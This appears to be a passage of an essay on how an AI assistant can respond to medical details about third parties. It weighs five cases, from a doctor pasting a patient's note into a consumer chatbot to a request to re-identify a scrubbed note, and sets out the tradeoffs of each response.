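5. **Refuse.** It declines the part of the request that would harm the third party, and helps with the rest if it can.

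A more intrusive response doesn't always protect people better. If Dr. Pruett has already sent the note, the provider still has the text when the assistant refuses, and he doesn't get his letter. Writing the letter with less of Dabney's information could protect her more, provided the product actually keeps her details out of memory.

The table applies the scale to the four cases from the legal discussion and to a stranger with a scrubbed note. The choices are judgments, and the last column gives the main point reasonable people could disagree on.

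| Case | Suggested response | What decides it | Where views may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor in an approved hospital tool | Help with less, and list what was left out | The contract covers the tool, but the letter's recipient may not need everything | Whether software should choose what to omit from a medical letter |
| Doctor in a consumer assistant | Help with less and add one sentence | Refusing can't undo the disclosure, but a reminder may prevent another | Whether helping encourages the habit |
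| Daughter with her mother's letter | Help without comment, and keep the diagnosis out of memory unless she asks | She already has the letter and needs to understand it | Whether to show a notice the first time |
| Manager with an employee's sick note | Answer from the dates; ask first if the request goes further | The manager has power over the employee's job | Whether the employer's own rules are enough |
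| User asking who a scrubbed note describes | Refuse before searching | The name would be new information, and someone removed it on purpose | Whether staff or researchers should be exceptions |

In the approved tool, leaving something out can be as risky as including it. The husband's HIV may look irrelevant to a hormone specialist, but a doctor might have a reason to mention it that isn't in the note. In a similar case in the draft standards for interpreters, an interpreter knows that a patient is pregnant but the specialist doesn't, so the interpreter asks the patient whether she is willing to share it. An assistant could likewise tell Dr. Pruett that it has left out the husband's diagnosis and let him restore it.

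The hardest case is a doctor who pastes a patient's note into a consumer assistant. If every assistant refused to work with named patients, doctors might switch to approved tools sooner. But Dr. Pruett might try a second chatbot instead, and then two companies would have the note. The model also has no sure way to distinguish real notes from the invented ones that teachers and software developers often use. A one-sentence warning seems a fair compromise, and it could suggest deleting the chat and using the clinic's tool. If Dr. Pruett pastes twenty notes a day, he should not see the warning every time.

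The daughter's case depends on an assumption that will sometimes be wrong. A son in a dispute over his mother's will might have photographed her letter without permission, and the assistant would receive the same text. If the assistant refused to explain it, he would still have the letter, and many honest carers would lose help too. If he asks for evidence that she is losing her memory, the assistant has more reason to be careful, because he wants a conclusion about her that the letter may not contain.

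The assistant can usually answer the manager's question about leave from the dates in the sick note and the employer's policy, without explaining acromegaly. If the manager then asks whether Dabney is likely to be ill again next year, the answer would be a guess about her health that could affect her career. Some people would leave that matter to employment law and the school district. The stronger view is that the assistant should at least ask why the manager wants to know, and should decline to predict her health for a decision about her job.

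Refusing to name the person in a scrubbed note is easier to defend, because it withholds a name the user doesn't yet have. Clinic staff who find an unlabelled printout can check their own records. A researcher testing a scrubber can ask which details remain risky without asking for a name. The assistant also has to withhold hints such as the town and the name of the school, which would lead almost anyone to Dabney.
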